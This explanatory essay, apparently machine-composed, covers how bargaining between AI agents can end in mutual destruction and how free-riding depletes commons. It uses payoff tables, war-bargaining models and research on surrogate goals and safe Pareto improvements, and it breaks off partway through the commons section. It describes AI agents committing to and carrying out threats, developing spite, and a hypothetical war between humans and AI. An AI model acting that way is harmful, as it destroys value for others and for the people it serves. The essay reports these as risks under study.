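# Mutual Destruction and Undersupplied Public Goods as Worst Cases of Conflict Between AI Systems

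## The two kinds of failure and how to tell them apart

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems increasingly work as agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps for a person, a company or a government. Agents that serve different parties often meet with goals that partly agree and partly conflict. They can all benefit from trading, sharing resources and settling disputes, but researchers who study the worst cases worry about two ways this can fail. Bargaining can break down, so that the agents go to war, carry out threats or wreck the thing they were fighting over. Or each agent can leave it to the others to provide a shared benefit, until a shared resource runs out or a useful project never starts.

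Making each agent loyal to its own user does not remove either danger. In their survey *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that agents faithfully serving different people can still come into conflict when those people's interests diverge.

Threats are the clearest example of a breakdown. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) describes a case in which Bob has handed some of his business decisions to an AI agent. A competitor, Alice, threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. If he refuses and Alice carries out the threat, she has wasted $100 and his business suffers. Matters get worse when both sides can commit to threats in advance. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) considers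 two agents that each commit to carrying out a threat unless the other gives way. If both commit at the same moment, neither can back down and both carry out their threats.

Hammond and colleagues give a low-stakes example of the overuse of a shared resource. An AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. One such assistant does little harm, but if thousands do this, people who want to eat out find nothing free, and restaurants hold tables for guests who never come. No assistant has threatened anyone, but each has taken a small private advantage and left everyone else to bear the harm, which is free-riding. The tables are a commons, a resource open to everyone in which each person's use leaves less for the rest. Free-riding also affects public goods, which nobody can be kept from using and which one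 agent's use does not reduce, such as a public list of software flaws that every agent reads and none helps maintain.

### Three payoff tables

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, sort interactions by how far the players' interests agree. At one extreme, whatever helps one player helps the others; at the other, as in chess, one player's gain is always the other's loss, so they have no reason to cooperate. Both failures occur in mixed-motive games, which fill the broad middle between these extremes. Two players with two actions each can face 144 different games, if games are distinguished only by how each player ranks the outcomes, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest.

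Three small games show the differences that matter. In each table, one player picks the row and the other picks the column, at the same time and only once. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's. The payoffs for the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken come from Clifton.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
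| Defect | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Here, "defect" means booking every table in town. Defecting gives a player a payoff of 0 instead of −1 if the other player cooperates, and −2 instead of −3 if the other player defects. Defecting is better either way, so both players defect and get −2, although both would have preferred the −1 they would get from mutual cooperation. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. It is also Pareto-inefficient, meaning that another available outcome is better for at least one player and worse for none.

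| Chicken | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Defect | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers head straight for each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Defecting means driving on. Clifton uses the same table for the exchange of threats, where defecting means committing to carry out a threat if the other side does not meet one's demands. The best choice now depends on what the other player does. If the other driver swerves, driving on gives a payoff of 1 and swerving gives 0. If the other driver drives on, swerving gives −1 and driving on gives −10. The game therefore has two equilibria, and in each one player yields while the other does not.

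In a third equilibrium, both players randomise. Suppose the other player defects with probability *q*. Cooperating then gives −*q* on average, and defecting gives (1 − *q*) − 10*q*, or 1 − 11*q*. These are equal when *q* is 1/10. If both players defect one time in ten, neither can do better by changing strategy. Each expects −0.1, and they crash on one play in a hundred.

| Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky | Bach | Stravinsky |
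|---|---|---|
| Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The last table comes from *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021), which deals with AI systems that separate companies train and then send to negotiate. In the game, two people want to go to a concert together but disagree about the composer. For AI agents, the two concerts might be two draft contracts, either of which both companies prefer to no contract. Both outcomes where the players choose the same concert are equilibria. The row player prefers Bach, with a payoff of 4 against 2 for Stravinsky, and the column player prefers Stravinsky, with a payoff of 2 against 1 for Bach.

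### Three sorting questions

The two kinds of failure can be told apart by whether failure leaves a player below its security level, whether the bad outcome is a Nash equilibrium, and whether there is one cooperative outcome or several that the players rank differently. A player's security level is the highest payoff it can guarantee itself by a fixed choice of action, whatever the others do. Each action has a worst possible payoff, and the security level is the highest of these. In Chicken, the worst payoff is −1 for cooperating and −10 for defecting, so the security level is −1.

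| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| The failure | Both defect | Both defect | Choices do not match |
| Payoffs in failure | −2, −2 | −10, −10 | 0, 0 |
| Security levels | −2, −2 | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Below the security level? | No | Yes, by 9 each | No |
| A Nash equilibrium? | Yes, the only one | No, though randomising players land there 1 time in 100 | No, though randomising players land there 5 times in 9 |
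| Cooperative outcomes | One | Several, ranked differently | Two, ranked differently |

Mutual destruction, in the strict sense, is a breakdown that leaves every side below its security level, the payoff it could have guaranteed itself. Only Chicken contains such an outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player that cooperates alone gets −3, which is below its security level of −2, but its partner gets 0. That is exploitation, which is tempting because the exploiter gains from it.

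The security level used here assumes a fixed choice, but the lecture notes *Non-Cooperative Games* let players randomise when they compute it. This makes no difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma or Chicken, but it does in the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky. The row player can guarantee itself an average of 4/3 by picking Bach one time in three, and the column player can guarantee 2/3 by picking Bach two times in three. A mismatch, which gives both players 0, would then fall short of the guarantee. But the guarantee holds only on average. Any single play can still end at 0, so neither player has lost anything it could have been sure of keeping. The fixed-choice version is therefore the better test of whether a failure destroys something.

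The sign of a payoff does not by itself show whether an outcome is destructive. In the Chicken table of *Non-Cooperative Games*, a crash has a payoff of 0, but it is still destructive because each driver could have guaranteed 1 by yielding.

### Why an equilibrium never falls below the security level

In any equilibrium, each player gets at least its security level. If a player were getting less, it could gain by switching to the action that guarantees that level whatever the others do, so the original choices would not be an equilibrium. Another set of lecture notes, *Regret Minimization and Security Strategies*, proves this for players who do not randomise. For players who do, the same reasoning applies to expected payoffs.

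The Prisoner's Dilemma equilibrium gives each player −2, exactly the security level. In Chicken, a player's equilibrium payoff is 1, −1 or an expected −0.1, none of which is below the security level of −1. The crash gives each player −10, which is below that level, so it cannot be an equilibrium. It may happen because randomising players are unlucky or, as Clifton points out, because each player aims for the equilibrium in which the other yields.

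Free-riding does not require such an accident, because every agent can foresee that the resource will be depleted and still gain nothing by holding back alone. Predicting the other player's move more accurately helps in Chicken, since a player who knows that the other will drive on does best to swerve. It doesn't change a player's best move in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is to defect whatever the other player does.

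None of these distinctions measures how large a loss is. If every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma is multiplied by a million, mutual defection still sits at the security level, but that level is now terrible. A commons that everybody depends on for food could be like that, because the others can always ruin it and an agent cannot guarantee itself more than the ruined commons provides. In Chicken, by contrast, mutual destruction can account for very little of the loss. In the version that *Regret Minimization and Security Strategies* uses, a crash gives each player 0, yielding guarantees 1, and if both yield each gets 100. The crash counts as mutual destruction because it falls 1 point below the security level. The other 99 points are forgone gains, the benefits that cooperation would have created.

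### Bargaining can fail without destroying anything

Bargaining can fail without being destructive, as Bach or Stravinsky shows. Stastny and colleagues define a bargaining problem as a game with several efficient equilibria over which the players have conflicting preferences. If the row player goes to Bach and the column player to Stravinsky, each plays its part in a different efficient equilibrium, and they reach neither. Both get 0, which is their security level, so they lose only the surplus from agreeing. Randomising does not solve the problem, because in the equilibrium where both players randomise, they still fail to coordinate five times in nine and have expected payoffs of only 4/3 and 2/3.

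The notes *Strictly Competitive Games* prove that players cannot miscoordinate by choosing strategies from different equilibria in a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. If each player uses its strategy from a different equilibrium, the resulting pair of strategies is also an equilibrium. An AI system could therefore play chess or Go very well without ever having faced this problem.

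In the symmetric version of the game, where the payoffs are 3, 2 and 2, 3, an obvious solution is to toss a coin that both players can see. This gives each player the same expected payoff and satisfies every impartial standard of fairness. In the asymmetric table, different standards favour different solutions. Bach has the larger total payoff, 5 against 4. Stravinsky gives more to the player who gets less, 2 against 1. A fair coin gives expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which maximises the product of the two payoffs, a standard that goes back to the mathematician John Nash. Stastny and colleagues call a clash between such standards normative disagreement. Two companies could each train an agent on a defensible idea of fairness and still end up with nothing because the ideas differ.

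Tests of AI models already include harmless-looking failures of this kind. In Battle of the Colors, a game from *VS-Bench* (2025), a red and a blue player move around a small grid. If both stand on the red block, red earns 2 points and blue earns 1. If both stand on the blue block, these payoffs are reversed. If they stand on blocks of different colours, both earn 0. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes the Nash demand game, in which two players each demand a share of 100 tokens. They get what they asked for if the demands add up to 100 or less, and otherwise both get nothing. The paper lists the demand game under negotiation and Chicken under risk, which makes sense because players whose demands clash lose the whole prize but still get their security level of zero. A high score on the demand game would therefore be little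 evidence of how a model behaves when the alternative to agreement is a collision, as in Chicken.

Chicken meets the definition of a bargaining problem because the two equilibria in which neither player randomises are efficient and the players rank them in opposite order. "Bargaining breakdown" therefore covers cases with and without destruction, so one has to check whether a given breakdown involves destruction.

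Real situations also involve more than one problem. Climate policy is a commons problem because each country gains from its own emissions and shares the damage. Countries could solve it by agreeing on who cuts how much, but reaching that agreement is a bargaining problem, and Stastny and colleagues cite disagreement about fairness as one of the hurdles. They also built a grid game for AI agents that combines the two problems. The agents must step on some coins together to collect them, which benefits one agent more than the other, while each is tempted by coins it can take alone. In such cases, the sorting questions apply separately to the choice between restraint and taking more, and then to the choice among agreements.

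### Competing uses of "conflict" and "social dilemma"

Writers on this subject define its main terms differently, so which cases a claim covers depends on the definition used. Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" for any Pareto-inefficient outcome of a mixed-motive interaction. This includes wars, lawsuits and the depletion of a natural resource, as well as all three failures in the tables. They acknowledge in a footnote that other writers use the word more narrowly, and explain that they want to separate these cases from miscoordination, their term for failures among agents with the same goal. That is a reasonable way to organise a catalogue of risks, but it means that a claim about "conflict" in their sense may cover cases in which the agents destroyed nothing.

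*When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) similarly defines costly conflict as an outcome to which all the agents involved prefer some other outcome. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system with broad abilities at or above the human level.) The opening post of the same series, Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, instead uses "conflict" to mean conflict that is costly by the writers' own values, such as a war that uses up resources people could have spent on things they value. The two definitions usually cover the same outcomes, but not always. Two spiteful agents might each prefer a ruinous war to any available settlement. The war is then efficient in the technical sense, because no available outcome is better for both agents, but humans still lose. A payoff table lists only the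 agents' payoffs, so anyone who cares about human losses has to count them separately.

The term "social dilemma" is harder to use because its definitions disagree about whether Chicken counts. Dawes (1980), in *Social Dilemmas*, requires that each individual gets more by defecting whatever the others do, and that all get more if all cooperate than if all defect. The Prisoner's Dilemma meets both conditions, but Chicken fails the first because a driver does better to swerve if the other drives on. Van Lange, Joireman and colleagues (2013), in *The psychology of social dilemmas*, consider this definition too strict. They require only that defection is tempting at times and that everyone is worse off if everyone gives in to the temptation, so Chicken counts.

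Clifton also counts Chicken as a social dilemma, using a formal test from the sociologists Macy and Flache. Mutual cooperation must pay more than mutual defection, more than cooperating alone, and more than the average of cooperating alone and defecting alone. Players must also have a motive of "greed" (defecting against a cooperator pays more than cooperating) or "fear" (defecting against a defector pays more than cooperating). The Prisoner's Dilemma table has both motives. Chicken has only greed, because a driver who expects the other to go straight does better by swerving. Clifton's numbers for Chicken narrowly fail the third condition, because mutual cooperation pays 0, the same as the average of 1 and −1. A slightly smaller payoff for driving on while the other swerves would fix this. Clifton adds that many disputes fit no such table, and for those turns to bargaining models of war,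 in which states negotiate over time and hold private information.

Recent papers on learning agents have added other definitions of a social dilemma. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) requires an incentive to defect and a total payoff at the Nash equilibrium below the best total available. This gives an odd result for Chicken, where the payoffs sum to 0 whether one driver yields (1 and −1) or both do, so there is no loss unless the players randomise. Dawes compared payoffs only within each individual, and noted that weighing one person's gains against another's can be difficult. *Competitive exploration in structured environments* (2026) makes the choice between these approaches explicit by separating "Pareto" dilemmas, where an alternative would leave both agents better off, from the wider class of "collective" ones. In its model, most of the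 strict dilemmas are conflicts of interest, in which no alternative stable equilibrium is better for both agents.

Almost nobody counts Bach or Stravinsky as a social dilemma. As Stastny and colleagues note, no agent gains from miscoordinating, so no agent is tempted to defect. A method that solves social dilemmas may therefore not help two agents that both want a deal but disagree about which one.

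To identify the failure in a real case, the reader has to ask the three questions about the agents' actual options, whatever the case is called. The reader then has to measure the loss against both the security level and what cooperation would have brought, including losses to people who were never players, and finally check the measurement, because an accurate score can still hide the failure. For example, two agents at the randomised equilibrium of Chicken average −0.1 each, well above their security level of −1, but they crash once in every hundred plays.

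## How bargaining between capable agents ends in destruction

If two agents can roughly foresee how a war would divide resources between them, they could agree on that division at the start and share what the fighting would have used up. Baliga and Sjostrom quote an older version of this argument, which says that the likely loser could pay off the likely winner and both would usually come out ahead of a war. Explaining a war therefore requires showing both that the two sides' interests clashed and why they missed or refused every settlement that would have suited them both.

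Researchers who study conflict between AI systems have largely adopted the standard explanations that political scientists developed for why bargaining between states ends in destruction. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) traces the approach to Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1960 that most conflicts are essentially bargaining situations. The basic model comes from *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995).

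### Settlements that beat war

Suppose two agents, A and B, dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability 0.6, and the war costs each side 10. A then expects 60 − 10 = 50 from war, and B expects 40 − 10 = 30. A prefers any share above 50 to fighting, and B prefers any share above 30. Any division that gives A between 50 and 70 and B the rest is therefore better than war for both.

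In Fearon's general version, the prize is worth 1, A wins a war with probability *p*, and war costs the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>. Both sides prefer a settlement to war if it gives A a share between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The width of this range is the total cost of the war, so the range exists whenever fighting costs anything. The model measures costs relative to the stakes, so a side that cares little about the prize has a high cost of war even if fighting would do that side little damage. The result assumes that there is one true probability of victory, that neither side likes to gamble on war, and that the sides can divide the prize finely. Fearon considers these assumptions fairly mild.

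The war in this example wastes 20, but it isn't mutual destruction in the strict sense. Either side can start it, so neither can guarantee itself more than it expects from fighting. That changes as war becomes more destructive. Clifton sets out a version in which each country either fights or surrenders, and surrendering yields 0. If war reduces each side's payoff by 10, both do better to fight than to surrender. If it reduces each side's payoff by 70, A expects −10 from war and B expects −30, so both would have done better to surrender. The greater losses turn the dispute into a game of Chicken, although the prize and the odds of winning stay the same.

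### Gambling on a weak opponent

Private information can make a rational agent risk war even though a safe settlement is available. Suppose B is either tough and would suffer 10 in damage from war, or weak and would suffer 35, and only B knows which. A tough B still expects 30 from war, but a weak B expects 40 − 35 = 5. A makes one final demand, and B either accepts it or fights.

If A leaves B 30, both types accept and A gets 70. If A leaves B only 5, a weak B accepts and A gets 95, but a tough B fights and A expects 50. Let *w* be the probability that B is weak. Leaving B only 5 is better for A when 95*w* + 50(1 − *w*) is more than 70, which means *w* is more than 4/9.

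At a probability of 0.8, A expects 86 from the harsh demand and 70 from the safe one, so it makes the harsh demand. War then breaks out in one dispute in five and destroys 20 each time. Despite these wars, the average joint value is 96 out of 100, which looks like near-perfect cooperation.

A higher cost of war makes A more careful, but only slowly. With the same 0.8 chance of a weak opponent, A keeps making the harsh demand until its own cost of war reaches 90. By then each war destroys 100, the value of the whole prize. Fearon proves more generally that, for a broad range of beliefs about B's cost, A's best demand carries some risk of war as long as A's own cost is small enough.

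Neither side makes a mistake in this example. A makes the same demand of both types of B, and only B's hidden cost determines whether war follows. This is why *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that explaining why a particular war began is like explaining why a coin landed heads.

A would learn nothing by asking B which type it is. A weak B would get 30 instead of 5 by claiming to be tough, so both types would give the same answer. Fearon shows that if messages don't directly affect either side's payoffs and A does not randomise its demands, A makes the same demand and runs the same risk as it would without communication. A signal of toughness is informative only if a weak side would not want to send it. Mobilising troops can be such a signal, but it also makes war more likely.

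In one of Fearon's historical cases, the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador on 21 July 1914 that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect because German leaders knew that Russia had reason to exaggerate. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

In 1904 Russia and Japan had difficulty bargaining because Japan's private information was too valuable to reveal. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how far its own army had improved. Telling the Russians this might have won concessions, but it would also have shown them how Japan planned to win.

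### Promises that nobody can enforce

Two sides that know everything about each other can still fight if they cannot trust each other to keep a bargain. Powell's main case is a shift in power. Suppose A and B share a new prize of 100 in every round. A war would destroy a fifth of each prize from then on, and the winner would keep the rest. A's chance of winning is 0.6 now but will rise to 0.9 in the next round.

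If B fights now, it expects 0.4 × 80 = 32 per round. If it waits, A will soon expect 0.9 × 80 = 72 from fighting and will accept no less, which leaves B at most 28 per round. Both sides would prefer a permanent deal that gave A 60 and B 40 to fighting now, but B knows that A would gain by breaking the deal once it is stronger. Even if A hands over this round's entire prize, B does better to fight now, provided that it values each round at more than about 94% of the one before. As Fearon points out, a declining side may attack because of the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it does not fear being attacked.

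For very patient agents, Powell's condition for war is that Δ(1 − *d*) exceeds *d*, where Δ is the rise in A's chance of winning and *d* is the fraction that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth of everything, the rise has to exceed 25 percentage points. If it destroys two fifths, the rise has to exceed 67 points. If it destroys at least half, no rise is large enough, so in this model a shift in power can't explain wars that destructive between very patient agents, though it can explain less destructive ones.

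An advantage in striking first creates the same difficulty. In the earlier example of a single prize of 100 and a war that costs each side 10, if A wins with probability 0.75 when it attacks first but only 0.5 when B does, A expects 65 from a surprise attack and B expects 40. A peaceful split would have to give them at least 105 in total, but the prize is worth only 100. Schelling suggested that each side's fear of a surprise attack could increase the other's, even when neither would want to attack a peaceful opponent. Fearon is sceptical, because two sides that prefer peace should be able to reach it by talking.

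Fearon listed a third explanation, a prize that the sides cannot divide, such as a throne. Powell argues that this is another commitment problem. The two sides could draw lots, giving A the prize with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. Their expected payoffs would be 60 and 40, compared with 50 and 30 from war. Clifton describes two countries that do this by running a war simulator they both trust and awarding the territory to the simulated winner. But after the draw, the loser has no reason to hand over the prize unless something binds it to the result.

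Powell also shows why better information does not always bring peace. In Fearon's model with full information, a threatened side always prefers making concessions to fighting, however large the concessions. Britain in 1939 does not fit that model. Uncertainty had delayed the war, because British leaders made concessions while they were unsure what Hitler wanted and became readier to fight as they grew more certain.

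In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the model to a war between humans and AI systems and expects both problems to be unusually severe. AI capabilities are hard to measure, so the two sides could easily disagree about who would win, and sudden jumps in capability would make any bargain short-lived. He adds that such a war might be hard to limit. Human armies can agree to spare each other's cities, but AI systems may have no cities or civilians for humans to spare in return.

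### Carrying out a threat that has failed

An agent that carries out a threat uses up resources after the threat has already failed. Once Bob has refused to leave the local market, the $100 that Alice spends on hostile advertisements gains her nothing. But if Bob knows that she will back down, the threat cannot work. Alice therefore has a reason to commit in advance to carrying it out.

Suppose that Bob's departure would be worth $400 to Alice. A binding threat is then profitable on average if Bob gives in more than one time in five. If he gives in three times in ten, Alice makes an average profit of $50 per threat while carrying out seven threats in ten. She could therefore choose to make threats even if she knew that most of them would fail.

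Agents may also fight to protect their reputation. Fearon describes governments that fight costly wars so that other states will not think them easy to push around, and small nations that fight losing wars to show they are hard to subdue. An AI agent that expects to meet many more opponents could reason the same way. It might also value punishment for its own sake.

Binding commitments become most dangerous when both sides make them. Anthony DiGiovanni gives an example in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), written for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which studies how to prevent such conflicts. Two AIs can each build a successor that will always demand 60% of some resource. Because each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either learns that the other has done the same.

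Two AIs can clash without either being reckless. Suppose that two uncommitted AIs would get 50 each, that an uncommitted AI would accept 40 from a committed one and leave it 60, and that a clash between two committed AIs would leave each with 10. An AI then does better to commit if it thinks the chance that the other has committed is below one in four. If both AIs think this, both will commit, and both will have misjudged the other. Each will end up 30 below its security level, the 40 it could have guaranteed itself by staying flexible.

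*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the resulting pressure on agents to commit as early as possible, before they have thought carefully about what to commit to. Transparency does not clearly help. Clifton notes that close monitoring could reveal a rival's commitment in time to avoid a clash. But it also makes committing more attractive, since throwing away the steering wheel in a game of Chicken only helps a driver if the other driver can see it.

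### Preferences that favour conflict

So far both agents have cared only about their own share. Clifton and colleagues point out that an agent may also dislike the other's success, enjoy taking risks, or prefer endless punishment to any settlement but its favourite. They think an agent would probably still see some downside to war, but even weaker forms of these preferences make every other cause of conflict worse, because they leave fewer settlements that both sides prefer to war.

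In the first example, both sides would normally accept any split that gives A between 50 and 70. If each side counts half of the other's payoff as a loss to itself, A insists on at least 56.7 and B concedes at most 63.3, so the range shrinks from 20 to less than 7. If each side counts all of the other's payoff as a loss, the range disappears. An agent that cares only about beating its opponent has this preference, and developers could produce one by accident. Clifton and colleagues warn that training that selects agents for outperforming their opponents rewards them for giving up some of their own payoff to hurt the others, much as evolution may have favoured spite in some animals.

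### A list of causes

Clifton and colleagues combine these explanations in a taxonomy of costly conflict between rational agents, which they believe is complete apart from a few implausible cases.

| Cause | Example | Possible in equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents hold private information and cannot or will not disclose it | A makes a harsh demand and B turns out to be tough | Yes |
| Agents cannot commit to a settlement | A cannot promise to hold back once it is stronger | Yes |
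| Agents can neither divide the prize nor draw lots for it | Two countries claim one holy site | Yes |
| Agents settle on a bad equilibrium although a better one exists | Two hunters each catch a hare when together they could catch a stag | Yes |
| Agents miscoordinate | Two AIs both lock in a demand for 60% | No |
| An agent fears that the other punishes cooperators | An agent refuses to offer conditional cooperation in case the offer itself provokes an attack | No |

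Their argument for completeness starts from a theorem about agents with no private information. If such agents can make conditional commitments and randomise together, any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it can guarantee itself can be reached in some equilibrium. So if every equilibrium is inefficient, the agents must lack one of these abilities or have private information. If an efficient equilibrium exists and they still miss it, they have either settled on a worse one or misjudged each other.

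The last column matters for how severe the failure is, because expected payoffs are guaranteed to reach the security level only in equilibrium. Agents that have misjudged each other, like the two AIs that both demanded 60%, have no such guarantee.

Clifton and colleagues call the argument informal, and it covers only agents that maximise expected utility. Clifton doubts that this describes every advanced AI system, since some may run on a messy set of learned rules of thumb. The Center on Long-Term Risk's overview of its work also lists a cause that the taxonomy does not name separately. Unreliable observations may lead an agent to punish a betrayal that never happened.

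### Would capable agents avoid war?

The most serious objection to these worries is that advanced AI systems could remove the causes of destructive conflict. An AI could let a rival inspect a copy of it, so the rival would not have to take its word. Two AIs could also jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty.

In the example where B is either tough or weak, letting B prove that it is tough would prevent war. Suppose that A promises 31 to any B that does so. A tough B would then provide proof, so A could conclude that a B that stayed silent was weak and give it 5. With a 0.8 chance that B is weak, A would expect about 90, more than the 86 it gets by gambling.

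Disclosure is harder when proving strength would weaken the side that discloses. If a tough B had to reveal secrets that cut its chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.3, it would expect only 20 from a war afterwards, and A could lower its offer to match. B would then rather keep quiet, as Japan did in 1904. More sophisticated agents might solve this too. They could exchange copies that inspect each other and report only what the bargain requires, or B could disclose its secrets only after A had bound itself not to exploit them. Clifton and colleagues accept that agents with these abilities would always have an efficient equilibrium.

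They give four reasons why war might happen anyway. Building a more transparent successor could take time, and an AI that stopped to do so might fall behind its rivals. AI systems may also become able to start destructive conflicts before they can redesign themselves or inspect each other. Even very advanced systems might lack the computation to check honest disclosures, if the only way to learn how willing a civilisation is to fight is to run vast simulations of it. Finally, disclosure doesn't solve the problem of commitments that agents have to make before they know what others have committed to.

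The first two reasons apply mainly to a transition period, and how much they matter depends on the unknown order in which abilities arrive. The limit on computation is speculative. Incompatible commitments are the most worrying of the four, because greater capability does not obviously remove the problem and a better ability to commit could make it worse. Clifton and colleagues suggest that agents could partly remedy this by committing in advance to a second round of bargaining if their first demands clash, and to a third if the second fails, but the agents would still have to choose compatible procedures.

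It is unclear whether smarter agents would find a complete answer. The post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) argued that an agent could resist the pressure by not simulating its rival before making its own commitment. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and now hopes only that the proposal would stop a small overlap between demands from growing into a disaster.

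Partial progress could also backfire. If Alice becomes better at binding herself, Bob may give in more often, but she may also make many more threats, and some will fail. People also can't safely leave the whole problem to later systems. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that even well-aligned early AIs will have to bargain with each other over the design of their successors, and a bad commitment made then could outlast those AIs.

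### Making a breakdown less destructive

Nobody can guarantee that bargaining will succeed, so some researchers try to reduce the damage when it fails. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed one such method in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it "surrogate goals" in 2017.

Bob tells his AI agent to treat Alice burning $100 of her own money as just as bad as her spending $100 on hostile advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. This threat costs her the same and is just as likely to work, so she loses nothing by switching. If the agent refuses and she carries it out, Bob's business is unharmed. Bob does not have to work out whether Alice would really have made a threat, or what a fair payment to her would be.

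The method works only if Alice believes that the agent treats the two threats alike. Even then, she has no reason to switch to threatening to burn money, since both threats serve her equally well. Bob could give her a reason by making his agent slightly less willing to give in to the original kind of threat, but this would change how the agent deals with people who don't know about the surrogate goal.

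Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can behave this way. They had GPT-4 generate scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand, which left 101. Each contains an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and they tested whether a model gave in to both equally often. Instructing the model to do so worked poorly. Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples, did much better, and so did a method that uses three separate prompts. In that method, the model first decides whether it faces a threat to burn money, then rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and then answers the rewritten version without seeing the original. The three-prompt method also had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour.

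The experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old, and the models did not behave sensibly without help. In early trials, some never gave in to any threat, while others gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The results show that the behaviour can be built into a model, but the method also depends on an opponent believing that the model has it, which the results do not show.

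Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to a game that leaves every player at least as well off no matter how they would have played the original. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) construct such an improvement for a version of Chicken. The players agree to play a symbolic game first and bind themselves to act on its result.

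| Choices | Original payoffs | Payoffs after the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Row dares, column swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Row swerves, column dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The extra value comes from an option that the column player would never choose without an agreement, because it hurts that player while greatly helping the other. Under the agreement, the column player takes this option and receives compensation. If both players dare, they draw lots to decide whether they crash, with probability 5/12, or both swerve.

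The agreement keeps some risk of a crash because, if a crash became harmless, both players would dare more often and the player with the stronger position would lose its advantage. The new payoffs preserve the strategic situation exactly. In the equilibrium where both players randomise, each dares one time in six before and after the agreement. Players who disagree about who would have won the original game can therefore still accept the change.

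Another scheme from Sauerberg and Oesterheld removes the crash. Before playing, the players sell an outsider a claim that pays out 24 if both of them dare. If both do, they swerve instead of crashing and pay the outsider. Each ends up exactly as badly off as after a crash, so the incentive to avoid a clash remains, but the outsider receives what the players lose and nothing is destroyed.

Agents using these methods still have to bargain over which safe improvement to adopt. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player, and found that safe improvements became much more common when the players could pay each other. But a game often has several improvements that favour different players, and payments tended to make the choice among them harder. DiGiovanni also warns that AI systems, or the people who oversee them, could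 lock in commitments that rule out an improvement before the agents adopt it.

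## How free-riding depletes a commons or leaves a public good unprovided

Free-riding can waste as much as a war, even when nobody makes a threat or misjudges an opponent. Economists study it with the public goods game, in which each player decides how much of a starting sum to put into a common pot. The organisers multiply the pot, often by two, and share it equally among all players, including those who gave nothing. The Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* explains that players profit most by giving nothing and living off the others.

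### A public good that nobody pays for

Suppose four players start with 10 each, and the organisers double whatever the players put into a shared pot and split it equally among all four. If all four contribute everything, the pot grows from 40 to 80 and each ends with 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps 10. If three contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the pot grows from 30 to 60 and everyone receives 15. The free-rider still has its original 10, so it ends with 25 while the contributors have 15.

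Whatever the others do, a player earns less by contributing than by keeping its money. Each unit contributed is doubled, but the contributor gets back only a quarter of that, or 0.5, so contributing 10 leaves it 5 poorer. In general, this dilemma requires a multiplier greater than 1 but smaller than the number of players (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*). If the multiplier stays the same, the incentive to contribute weakens as the group grows. With 100 players, a contributor would get back only 0.02 of each unit.

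As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium is for nobody to contribute, and it is stable. If one player contributes everything, it ends with 5, while the other three gain from its contribution and end with 15, so they have no reason to copy it.

But the loss is limited, because any player can guarantee itself 10 by keeping its money. When cooperation fails, everyone gets 10, so the group forgoes a gain of 40 but keeps what it started with.

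### A commons that shrinks with use

A commons is more dangerous because harvesting the resource now slows its later growth. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, distinguish the stock of a resource from the flow that users can harvest, which depends on the remaining stock.

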